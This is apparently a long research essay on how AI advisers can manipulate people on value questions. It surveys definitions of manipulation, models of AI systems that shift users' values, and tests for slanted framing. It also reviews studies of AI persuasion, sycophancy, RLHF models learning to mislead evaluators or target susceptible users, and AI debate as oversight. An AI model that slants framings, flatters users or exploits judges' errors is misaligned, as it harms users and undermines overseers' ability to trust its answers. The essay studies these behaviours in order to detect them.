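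If influence is not wrong in itself, definitions of manipulation disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. To see where they differ, suppose an adviser is rewarded when the council picks option A, which spends the money now. Its answer opens with a family about to lose its home and gives the correct number of households that A would get out of debt. It describes the investment fund as money kept from people who need it. The last line mentions that the town's largest employer will probably close within twenty years. Every statement is true and no important fact is missing, but the answer is slanted.

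### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In their 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation rely on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

The adviser has an **incentive**, since it gains when the council picks A. But it would have the same incentive if it argued fairly for A, and a model can manipulate without an incentive by imitating manipulative writing.

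A system has **intent**, in their sense, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. A definition without intent would count a one-off accident during training as manipulation, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. One approach is to change how people respond to the system and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. For example, a tester could tell the adviser that this council cares more about thrift than sympathy. If the adviser then opens with a paragraph about the cost of evictions instead of the family, but makes the same recommendation, it is probably choosing frames for their effect. This wouldn't prove manipulation, because good teachers also adapt their explanations to their audience.

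**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. The councillors can see the story about the family, and may know that the adviser is arguing for A. They probably don't know that training favoured this opening because it won over earlier judges. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which kinds of ignorance matter. Asking the councillors might not help, because people can be wrong about what influenced them and tend to agree with whatever a question suggests (acquiescence bias).

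**Harm** means the person would have been better off without the influence. Some influence that looks manipulative seems beneficial. Making people organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, largely because people stay with the default. In the windfall case, though, the slanted answer harmed the council only if A was the worse choice, and the council was asking which choice was better. A test for harm therefore can't settle whether an adviser manipulated someone on an ambiguous value question unless the tester has already decided the answer.

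### What philosophers count as manipulation

Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers cases like the subliminal advertising of popular stories, but not the adviser, because the councillors read its answer and think about it. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) proposes a looser standard, on which an influence can be manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. The adviser might be manipulative by that standard, depending on how much engagement is sufficient. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would go too far, since graphic warnings about smoking work partly through fear and few people think they are obviously manipulative.

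Another view focuses on hidden influence. Nissenbaum, Roessler and Susser (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think its deeper harm is to people's autonomy, beyond any money it costs them. Framing fits this account well because people rarely notice its effect on them. But people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are usually obvious. The account also poses a practical problem for a protocol designer, because a notice saying that the adviser gains if the council picks A would make the influence less hidden without removing the slant.

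On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that it is fine to draw attention to a true and important fact, but manipulative to make it more salient than its relevance to the decision deserves. This is close to the earlier model of a judge with salience weights. If present need deserves a weight of 0.48, an answer that raises it to 0.53 is manipulative even though every word is true.

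Of the accounts so far, the trickery account best describes the adviser's slant, but applying it requires knowing how much weight a consideration deserves. Some of its defenders use the influencer's own standard. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's theory as centred on what the influencer intends. By that standard, an adviser that sincerely thought present need deserved more weight would not be manipulating anyone, and it is unclear whether a model with no view on the matter would be. Other defenders use an objective standard, which in the windfall case requires deciding how much present need matters compared with the future.

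Other philosophers treat manipulation, or at least some forms of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. A patient might take a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor, without being convinced that it is the best choice. The adviser's answer puts no such pressure on the council, though it would if the adviser added that anyone who votes for B will have to explain the decision to the family. Noggle accepts that on the pressure view, merely making a fact more salient doesn't seem manipulative.

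Trickery and pressure look so different that some philosophers define manipulation as either one. Noggle has since suggested that both work by causing mistakes, with trickery giving people faulty mental states and pressure getting them to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and that cases can only resemble clear examples more or less closely.

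Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation fits trained AI systems most naturally. On his view, a manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Training that rewards only the judge's verdict is indifferent in this way, because it reinforces a reason and a trick equally if they win equally often. An adviser trained this way could then be manipulative without intending anything. But on this definition, the text of an answer isn't enough to identify manipulation, because an adviser trained to inform people might write the same text.

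A protocol designer doesn't have to settle this debate. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, identifying the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and then asking whether that feature is a problem is often more useful. For value questions, a practical definition is that an answer manipulates a judge to the extent that its effect depends on the judge not hearing the main opposing framings, not knowing how the answer was chosen, or not having time to think. This definition is based on considered judgement and doesn't require the designer to know the right answer. It also covers an adviser that slants its case for the option the judge would have chosen on reflection.

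### When the AI can change the values that score it

These definitions mostly concern a single answer. An AI that advises people over a long period might change what they value, which makes it unclear which values to judge it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The standard model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores the move from state s to state s′ through action a. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. The rule for change becomes

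T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′. One piece of advice can therefore change both the town and the councillor.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob currently doesn't want the AI to do this, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if he did become one, he would want to see them all the time. They call such a situation normatively ambiguous, because no policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

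Suppose the AI is scored at each moment by the values Bob holds then. Its first attempt to influence him scores −100 because he objects. Each later attempt scores +100 because his values have changed. Influencing Bob therefore earns a positive total score if the AI counts rewards over three or more steps. Similarly, a councillor who now cares most about the poor might object to a ten-year campaign in favour of the fund, but might be grateful for it once it had changed their values.

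Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI influenced someone by comparing what happened to the person's values with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. They then examine eight objectives that a designer might give the AI.

| Objective | Values that score the AI | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
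| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The AI may stop the person from changing their mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help improve those values, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, as long as the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
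| Myopic reward | Current values, one step at a time | Influence that pays immediately remains, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the words "money kept from people who need it" change what a rater cares about, the rater scores the answer by those changed values.

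Initial reward can still lead to influence, even though the AI gains nothing from winning over the later person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the AI will work to keep him one.

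Making the AI short-sighted prevents slow campaigns of influence, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so only an AI that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

ParetoUD is more cautious. It first rules out any policy that even one of the person's possible reward functions rates as worse than having no AI. From the remaining policies, it picks one whose rating under one reward function can't be raised without lowering its rating under another. In the town example, the AI could find a cheaper way to run both options, since that would please people who favoured either. It couldn't give advice that made B more likely if some version of the councillor would still prefer A. The rule protects people by preventing the AI from recommending an option on the questions where they most disagree with their possible future selves.

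Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept caution that may leave an AI with little to do or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model assumes that the AI knows the person's possible values and how they change, so these failures don't come from a lack of information. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

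### Which changes of value are legitimate?

The obvious way to avoid that choice would be to forbid only illegitimate changes. But there is no agreement on which changes those are.

One suggestion is to ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This respects the person who has to live with the result, but successful manipulation can produce approval too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

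Asking people beforehand would have protected Alice. A platform could, for example, ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. But people's first answers can be wrong, and holding people to them would also block changes they had good reason to make. A councillor who had never thought about residents in 2075 couldn't be expected to agree beforehand to start caring about them.

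A designer could instead compare the change with what would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that choosing this baseline involves a hidden value judgement. Without a recommender system, people might still have drifted towards more extreme political views. It is also unclear whether "without the system" means a random feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Without its AI, the council might have listened to the local paper or its most persuasive member, and neither is neutral.

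Another approach, taken from the philosophical accounts, is to judge a change of mind by how it came about. A councillor who changes their mind because of a good argument has changed legitimately, even if they didn't expect to. But people disagree about which processes respect autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice to its target, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject every form of it, since courtship often involves some. Critics reply that false beliefs and pressure do reduce autonomy, because they make it harder for people to achieve their own ends.

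Mathematics alone is unlikely to resolve this. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that changing the story behind Bob's example, while keeping every state and reward the same, can make the influence seem desirable. Judging the process is probably still the best option for value questions, because it leaves room for people to learn but doesn't treat their final approval as proof that nothing went wrong. But an AI that has advised a council for years may have changed the people who judge the process. Designers should therefore record the judges' views before the advice begins, and keep some judges who never receive it.

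### Measuring an adviser's pull

A designer can measure influence without first deciding whether it was legitimate. Suppose 400 people agree to judge the windfall question, and the designer randomly assigns 200 to each of two advisers. Both advisers use the same model and have the same facts, but one is rewarded when the judge picks A and the other when the judge picks B. In this invented experiment, 62 per cent of judges choose A after hearing the adviser for A, compared with 41 per cent after hearing the adviser for B.

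The gap is 21 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 200) ≈ 0.049

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±10 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of roughly 11 to 31 points. Because people were assigned to advisers at random, a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the result, and we can conclude that the adviser's reward changed the verdicts.

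The best estimate is that at least a fifth of the judges gave a verdict that depended on which adviser they heard. The actual share could be higher, because anyone who reacted against their adviser would cancel out someone who followed theirs.

The gap does not show which verdict is right. Both figures come from judges who heard a slanted case, so the share who would favour A on reflection could be 41 per cent, 62 per cent, or a figure outside that range. The midpoint of 51.5 per cent is not necessarily more accurate, since one adviser may be better at slanting. Even if the designer knew that 55 per cent would favour A on reflection, that would describe the judges' views, and the town might still have reasons to decide differently.

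The gap also doesn't show how much of the influence was manipulation. The adviser for A might have explained how debt leads to eviction, and the adviser for B how the fund would earn money. Judges who learned something from either explanation would contribute to the gap. A third group that read a balanced answer would help by providing a baseline. If 52 per cent of 200 such judges chose A, the estimate would be that the adviser for A moved verdicts by 10 points, with an interval from almost 0 to about 20. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many judges. The balanced answer would also frame the choice in its own way, so people who favour each option should help write it.

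Carroll and colleagues note that manipulating people for research is ethically problematic and that some effects take too long to appear in a laboratory. Simulated judges avoid the ethical problem, but they are useful only if they react to framing as people do.

### The opposite framing, disclosure and delay

The next step is to give judges what they lacked because of the slanted answer and measure how much of the gap remains. Each of the three tests below supplies one of these things, and the judges then give their verdict again.

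In the **reframing test**, judges read the strongest case for the other option. Suppose those who first read the answer for A now read the answer for B, and vice versa. If the shares choosing A become 53 and 49 per cent, the gap has fallen from 21 points to 4, with an interval from about −6 to 14. Most of the first gap then probably depended on judges reading only one side. Some people change their verdicts just because they are asked twice, so another group should reread the original answer before giving a second verdict. The order also matters, because the most recent answer may be the most vivid.

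A verdict can fail this test even if the adviser was fair. On an ambiguous value question, a judge may go back and forth between two honest cases because their considered judgement is nearly balanced. Repeating the test with a balanced first answer helps to show whether the instability comes from the question or from the adviser's slant. It probably comes from the question if verdicts are just as unstable after the balanced answer, and from the slant if they are much more stable.

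In the **disclosure test**, judges learn how the adviser earns its reward and what technique it used. For the slanted answer, they could be told that it opens with a family because earlier judges who read that opening chose A more often. A judge who changes their verdict after learning this was probably relying on something they don't endorse as a reason. But a judge who keeps their verdict may still be influenced by the frame, because knowing about an effect doesn't always remove it. The investors in Barron and Fries's study followed biased advisers even though they knew the advisers had no extra information.

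Disclosure can also push people too far the other way. A warning about an emotional opening might lead a councillor to ignore the family entirely, although its eviction is a real consequence of choosing B. The designer can check for this by attaching an equally detailed notice to a balanced answer. If verdicts change just as much, the notice itself is affecting them. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can find an influence easy to resist even when it isn't transparent, so a verdict isn't suspect just because nobody disclosed the technique.

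The **delay test** asks for the verdict again after about two weeks. It is best at catching effects that depend on a passing emotion or on whatever came to mind first. If the gap disappears, though, the judges may have forgotten good arguments, so they should be able to reread the factual material before answering. They also shouldn't talk to the adviser in the meantime, or the test will measure the adviser's continued influence. A gap that lasts is harder to interpret, because the effects of a sound argument and a thorough change in someone's values can both last two weeks. Like Bob after his conversion, a judge may sincerely stand by a verdict that their earlier self would have rejected. Only a record of their views from before the advice began could reveal this.

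## What AI advisers have been found to do

Many experiments in which a single AI advises a person or presents arguments to them leave little doubt that an AI adviser can change people's minds. A smaller but still fair amount of evidence suggests that training an AI on people's approval makes it more flattering or more misleading. There is almost no direct evidence that such training teaches an AI to slant its framing of value questions, although the incentive gives reason to expect it.

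Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. If researchers instruct an AI to argue for option A, the experiment can show how far people shift toward A, but not what the AI would have learned to do if it had been trained on their approval.

### Persuasion on public policy

The most thorough test of how much an AI can change people's opinions is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an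 AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points relative to the comparison group. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their old conversations. After coaching, they raised agreement by 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

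The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups in the study, the number of claims correlated closely with the amount of persuasion. The researchers can't say why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An adviser that gave a councillor 37 facts in favour of A would also leave the councillor little room to think about B, even if every fact were true.

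Many of the claims were false, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

Support for a policy can depend on both facts and values, and the experiments don't separate the two. Someone might come to support a policy because they learned what it would cost, or because they now care more about the people it would help.

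In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. For this experiment, the researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

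Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance. The fading would offer little protection to a council that voted the same day it heard from an adviser.

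The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the numbers may not apply to a council chamber, where people know each other and can interrupt.

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello and colleagues (2024) had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss them with ChatGPT. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that belief fell by 20 per cent on average and had not significantly recovered two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a report by Luettgau and colleagues (2026) that talking to an AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet, but they also cite a 2026 experiment in which AI dialogue led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In their own study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. It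 seems that dialogue with an AI can correct beliefs when the AI is accurate and trying to inform, but people can't be relied on to notice when it isn't.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Research on moral advice from chatbots began with the bridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In a 2023 study, Krügel and two co-authors asked ChatGPT, in different words each time, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People who read one of these answers tended to follow it. Among those who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 per cent thought pushing was right after reading advice in favour, compared with 25 per cent after reading advice against.

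Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments persuade people or its recommendation alone is enough. They deleted the argument from some answers and left only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" and did not mention ChatGPT. The results cover 1,269 people.

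| Stated source | Argument included? | Thought pushing was right, after advice for it | Thought pushing was right, after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Neither including the argument nor changing the stated source made a detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people who face a choice between two bad options welcome any way out and justify it to themselves afterwards.

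The gaps between the last two columns, 43 to 59 percentage points, may overstate the effect on ordinary users. The researchers counted only participants who could later correctly identify their adviser and the advice, which excluded people who weren't paying attention. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment can't show whether advice for or against pushing had more effect. The advice also dates from December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

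Landes and colleagues used problems people are more likely to bring to a chatbot. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote advice for each side. The advice for breaking the promise called the higher price a "fair market opportunity", while the advice for keeping it was about trust and integrity. In the first study, 189 British participants read advice on six such dilemmas and marked their answers on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice.

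As in the bridge experiment, the stated source had no detectable effect on how closely participants followed the advice, even though they rated a philosopher with a doctorate as more trustworthy than GPT-4o. Among participants who thought an AI had advised them, the two kinds of advice produced clearly different answers in only three of the six dilemmas.

The second study tested whether people would discount advice from an AI with a bad track record. Each of the 490 participants first gave their view of a dilemma, then questioned an AI that the researchers had set up to be either useful or ridiculous. When one participant asked the ridiculous version how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Both versions then gave the same advice on the original dilemma. Participants changed their answers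 in the direction of the advice, and the AI's earlier performance had no detectable effect on how far they moved. The researchers used only two dilemmas, picked because the advice on them had worked in the first study, so the size of the change isn't typical.

People don't accept everything an adviser tells them. In a third study, Landes and colleagues found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. They conclude that people judge each reply by whether it seems good enough, not by whether the adviser has earned their trust.

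This helps to reconcile the experiments with surveys in which people are wary of such advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which more than 2,600 participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. In the experiments, distrusting the adviser did not protect people from its influence. A town therefore couldn't rely on its councillors' scepticism, or find out how much an AI had influenced them by asking whether they trusted it.

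There is limited evidence that changes in moral judgement last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness if it was below.

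Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings that it had tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though these figures come from only 26 people. Average ratings in the control condition did not change significantly. The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant.

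Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The control condition mixed high and low ratings, so drift from the two ends could have cancelled out in its average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but an experiment that pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts was also inconsistent. A small overall change appeared right after the conversation but was gone two weeks later.

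### Flattery about people's own conduct

The advisers in these experiments tried to change people's minds. A sycophantic adviser instead tells people what they already believe or want to hear, because that wins approval. A councillor with such an adviser would keep the same opinion but might hold it more confidently than the arguments justified.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy in advice about personal conduct. They gave 11 AI models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or were considering. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the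 models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The models endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful acts that included lying and forging a signature.

Reddit's readers aren't an authority on ethics, but the result also held when the researchers used other people's judgements. The models included older systems such as GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, so the rates may be different for current ones.

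Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical AI. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

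These gaps are between support and criticism, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, explaining that people often read replies meant to be neutral as mild support. The experiments therefore show that the adviser's stance matters, but not how much of the effect comes from flattery.

Using a machine-like tone instead of a warm one did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Neither did telling them that an AI had written the reply, although this made them trust the reply less.

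Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to return to the adviser that gave them. Some described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view.

### Training on approval

If people give flattering answers higher ratings, training on those ratings should produce more flattery. Cheng and colleagues made their experimental AI sycophantic themselves, so they did not test this prediction, but earlier research did.

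Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy to the human preference data that developers use in training. People comparing two answers were more likely to choose the one that agreed with the user's views, so training a model to predict and satisfy their choices rewarded agreement.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. This is judge hacking, or winning a judge's verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by giving the better answer. The researchers could detect it by checking the evaluators' verdicts against known answers, which the council's questions don't have.

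A model may also learn to manipulate only some users. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to treat users susceptible to manipulation differently from everyone else. A tester who didn't seem susceptible could easily miss the manipulation.

In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, prosecutors invented more evidence as training went on. Together with these studies, that result is good evidence that rewarding approval or persuasion can produce flattery and deception. The studies do not show how often this happens in commercial products, where developers combine approval with other rewards and test for some kinds of bad behaviour.

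The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Along with several other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

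Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

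OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the new reward from the other changes made at the same time, so the case can't show that thumbs-up ratings alone made the model sycophantic. It is clearer evidence of a problem with using approval as a test, because OpenAI decided within days to withdraw a version that had done well with trial users. User feedback also helped to reveal the mistake, since it was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it made that decision. People may like a flattering answer when they read it but object to a product that flatters them constantly.

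### Steering the framing of value questions

None of these studies shows that training on approval teaches an AI to choose slanted frames for value questions. In the experiments on persuasion and moral advice, the researchers told the AI which side to take or chose which advice participants would see. Most of the evidence on training concerns agreement, flattery or false statements. An adviser could call a town's windfall "the town's inheritance" because earlier judges liked the phrase, without agreeing with the user, flattering them or saying anything false.

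In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. Leaving someone out changes what stands out to the reader without saying anything false. A councillor who favoured A could get a similar answer that dwells on struggling families and omits the people who will live in the town in fifty years. But the researchers had deliberately chosen or produced replies that supported the user, so the result suggests that flattering replies can also frame an issue selectively, not that training on approval causes this.

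The two pieces of advice about the laptop are closer to the framing in the windfall example. Both start from the same facts, but one presents the sale as a matter of money and the other as a matter of trust, and their readers gave different answers. However, each passage also told people what to do. In Landes and colleagues' third study, a recommendation with no reasons worked about as well as one with good reasons, and Krügel and colleagues found the same for the bridge dilemma. Some of the influence in these experiments therefore probably came from the recommendation itself, not from how the advice described the choice. If so, an adviser that described both of the town's options fairly and then ended with "choose A" could still change many votes.

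Hackenburg and colleagues also found little sign that the AI's advantage over human persuaders came from its choice of words. The AI used fewer words that express strong conviction than people did, though it also hedged less, and controlling for these differences did not reduce its lead. The analysis covered how forcefully persuaders write but not broader framing, such as whether they call a proposal an investment or a cut, so it does not show how much that framing contributed.

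AI advisers may influence people even when nobody has told them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary conversations with chatbots about politics can shift people's views. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted users' attitudes on social issues through the words they suggested, even when the researchers had warned users about the bias.

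An AI adviser's answer can also depend on how the person asking frames the question. ChatGPT's changing answers about sacrificing one person to save five are an early example. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a later study in which language models favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. A council that asked "Should we spend the windfall?" might therefore get different advice from one that asked "Should we hold the windfall back?", even if the AI favoured neither option. This could happen without any reward for approval, so changing the reward might not fix it.

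Researchers could test directly whether training on approval produces slanted framing. They could train one copy of a model on people's immediate approval of its answers to ambiguous value questions, and another on people's considered judgements. Both copies would then answer new questions from users who had revealed which way they leaned and from users who hadn't. If training on approval does produce slant, the first copy should more often open with considerations that suit the user and leave out those that don't, even when both copies state the facts equally accurately. The researchers would also have to include questions with a wide margin, where the incentive should produce much less slant.

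## When an opposing debater corrects a slanted frame and when it does not

A single adviser can slant an answer because nobody else in the conversation has a reason to object. Debate gives a second AI that reason, since it wins only if the first one loses. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a particular kind of question and judge. They hope that, if it does, both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

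But a frame can be slanted without containing a lie. In the case of the town's windfall, debate helps only if slanting the choice is also harder than correcting the slant.

### How a debate reaches something the judge can check

Each debater attacks one weak point in what the other has just said rather than listing every argument, and the exchange narrows until it reaches a statement the judge can assess.

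Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some very large number. The same method would work on the town's figures. Suppose the debater for A says that 600 of the town's 1,024 households are in serious debt, when the true number is 400. The council has no time to check them all, so the debater for A must say how many of the 600 are in each half of the town. At least one of these figures must be too high, and the opponent says which. The debater for A must then divide that half in the same way. After ten divisions they are arguing about a single household, and the council can look at its records. The council can therefore reject a false claim about the whole town by adding some numbers and reading one file. If the original figure had been true, honest answers would have survived every challenge.

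In theory, adding an opposing debater greatly expands the range of problems a judge can settle. A judge who can make only quick checks can normally accept an answer from a single AI only if it comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, because it assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power.

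The method depends on the last step, where the council reads the file. Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't itself be a lie. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) therefore lists "some checkable facts" among the things a good debate experiment needs.

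### When both debaters say only true things

Now suppose the debaters agree on every forecast. The debater for A describes a family about to lose its home, and the debater for B describes the wages workers will lose when the large employer closes. Neither says anything false, so neither has a lie to refute. They disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves.

The debaters can still break this disagreement into smaller claims. Some will be factual, such as whether an eviction does lasting harm to children, and the debate can settle those. But eventually they will reach the claim that a benefit now counts for more than an equal benefit later. The council can compare that claim only with its own convictions and reactions, and its reactions, unlike a household's records, can change with the debaters' wording.

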